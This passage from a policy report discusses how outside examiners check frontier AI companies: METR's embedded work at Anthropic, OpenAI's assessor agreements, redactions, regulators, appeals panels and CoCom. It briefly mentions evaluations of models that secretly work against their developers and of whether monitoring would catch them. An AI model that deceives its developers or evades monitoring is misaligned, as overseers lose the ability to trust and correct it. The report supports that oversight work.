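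His most ambitious proposal is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company uses internally. He expects this and the published safety cases to bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to look for flaws. He admits that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

Some of this already happens. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of using its models to automate research, and expected the company to revise the public report to match. But a public version can leave out important details. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version,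 it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

Kokotajlo thinks company leaders exaggerate the harm of telling rivals more. The larger risk may come from giving access to so many people. Anthropic's distillation complaint described fraudulent accounts that averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, 10,000 researchers would produce 6.7 million exchanges, and someone copying the model could hide among them. The developer could monitor the researchers and close suspicious accounts, so terrorists would still find it hard to misuse the model, and a state would still have to steal the weights. The developer could also end the access if it proved a mistake, but rivals would keep what they had learned from the published results.

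### Examiners inside the company

Readers of a safety case cannot see what the company left out, but an outside examiner might. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examiners have to work inside the company. It points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before there was a finished model to test.

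In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require METR to remove kinds of sensitive information that the two agreed on in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage qualifies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

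METR's next report showed how much these redactions can matter. It drew on records and interviews from August 12 to October 29, so much of the work predated the new arrangement. By Brinsa's account, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was probably about double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Such a speedup could lengthen Anthropic's lead, unless its rivals speed up too.

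Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR could still say where a redaction affected its conclusions.

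Redactions were much lighter in an earlier METR study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it lists, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference probably reflects the subject, since evidence about how fast a company is advancing, and why, is also what its competitors most want to know.

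OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would notice | Information from talks with staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
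| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

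Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask assessors to postpone publication. A delay can be reasonable if a report describes a weakness the company has not yet fixed, but it also leaves the public less time to object.

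Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has been unusually open about the conditions of its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will work at the company for six weeks without payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on their requests for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It cannot publish results about internal models, which is especially restrictive because outsiders know least about those models.

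Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

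These examinations inform the public, but they are a weak check on the companies' power. None of the examiners can stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a government agency that can punish the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

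Gyges underestimates what information can do. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic prompted new calls for regulation. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and since 2024 it has had the authority to delay a release. An examiner can therefore warn someone who has the power to act, though at OpenAI that is still someone within the organization.

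The examiners are also looking at only part of the problem. METR's study at Anthropic and the four projects at OpenAI cover what models can do and how they behave, but not whether a company was right to refuse a customer or whether it favors customers it has close ties to.

### Who else could decide

A national regulator could bind every developer in its country, which no single company can do. Anthropic supports giving the US government the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but it objected to the June order, partly because it had received only verbal evidence of a problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes that order as an escalation in the use of export controls. A law requiring written evidence and a hearing would make such an order harder to misuse but slower to issue.

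Regulators can come to depend on the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. Asawa and Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nearly everyone who understands frontier models well works for the companies that build them. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Large AI companies might also welcome expensive tests that their smaller competitors could not afford.

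A regulator can also be too cautious or too slow. The public will blame officials if a model they approved is used in an attack, but hardly anyone will notice a break-in that a rejected model would have prevented. If a review takes six months and open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, foreign developers may have published an equally capable model by the time the review ends.

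Asawa and Gonzalez propose reducing the dependence on companies by creating public-interest institutions that do frontier research, with long-term funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. These institutions could train the experts a regulator needs. But frontier research is so expensive that they would probably rely on AI companies for computing power, and donors could withdraw their funding.

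An independent appeals panel would address the narrower problem of verification turning away honest applicants. A hospital or researcher could ask it to overrule the developer. Similarly, the European Union's Digital Services Act lets social media users take a platform's decision to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to rule and cannot bind the platform. For AI, 90 days would use up much of a typical lead, and a company under attack needs an answer within hours. A panel could grant temporary access in emergencies, but attackers would fake emergencies to get it. The developer might also be unable to explain a refusal without revealing how it detects misuse. A panel would therefore suit researchers better than victims of an attack, and it could not provide access to a model that the developer shares with nobody.

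A body of several states would suit the problem better in principle, because people can download published weights anywhere. One government would also find it harder to cut off everyone else. Western governments tried something like this from 1949 to 1994 through CoCom, a committee that agreed which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each member had a veto and enforced the rules itself. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

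CoCom's members were allies, but a body that included both the United States and China would have to choose which facts to share with governments that spy on each other, and either country could block a decision. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris had 64 signatories, but not the United States or Britain, even though it imposed no limits on advanced models. Governments might agree more easily on how to test models than on who may use them. A national regulator could start sooner than an international body, but it could not stop a foreign company from publishing its models' weights.

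### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below assume that the developer still makes the decisions and carries out the arrangement competently, except that under tiered release officials set the thresholds. "Fair" protection against states means that a government would have to steal the weights, which the most capable governments may manage. Tiered release is rated lower because researchers would hold copies outside the developer's control. Publishing the evidence is rated "fair" for spreading control because outsiders would know enough to object, though they could not make the decision themselves.

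| Arrangement | Protection against terrorists | Protection against states | Spread of control | Ability to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for verified users | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Delayed release of weights | Poor once the delay ends | Poor once the delay ends | Good | Poor once the delay ends |
| Release tied to tested risk | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Published evidence, closed weights | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
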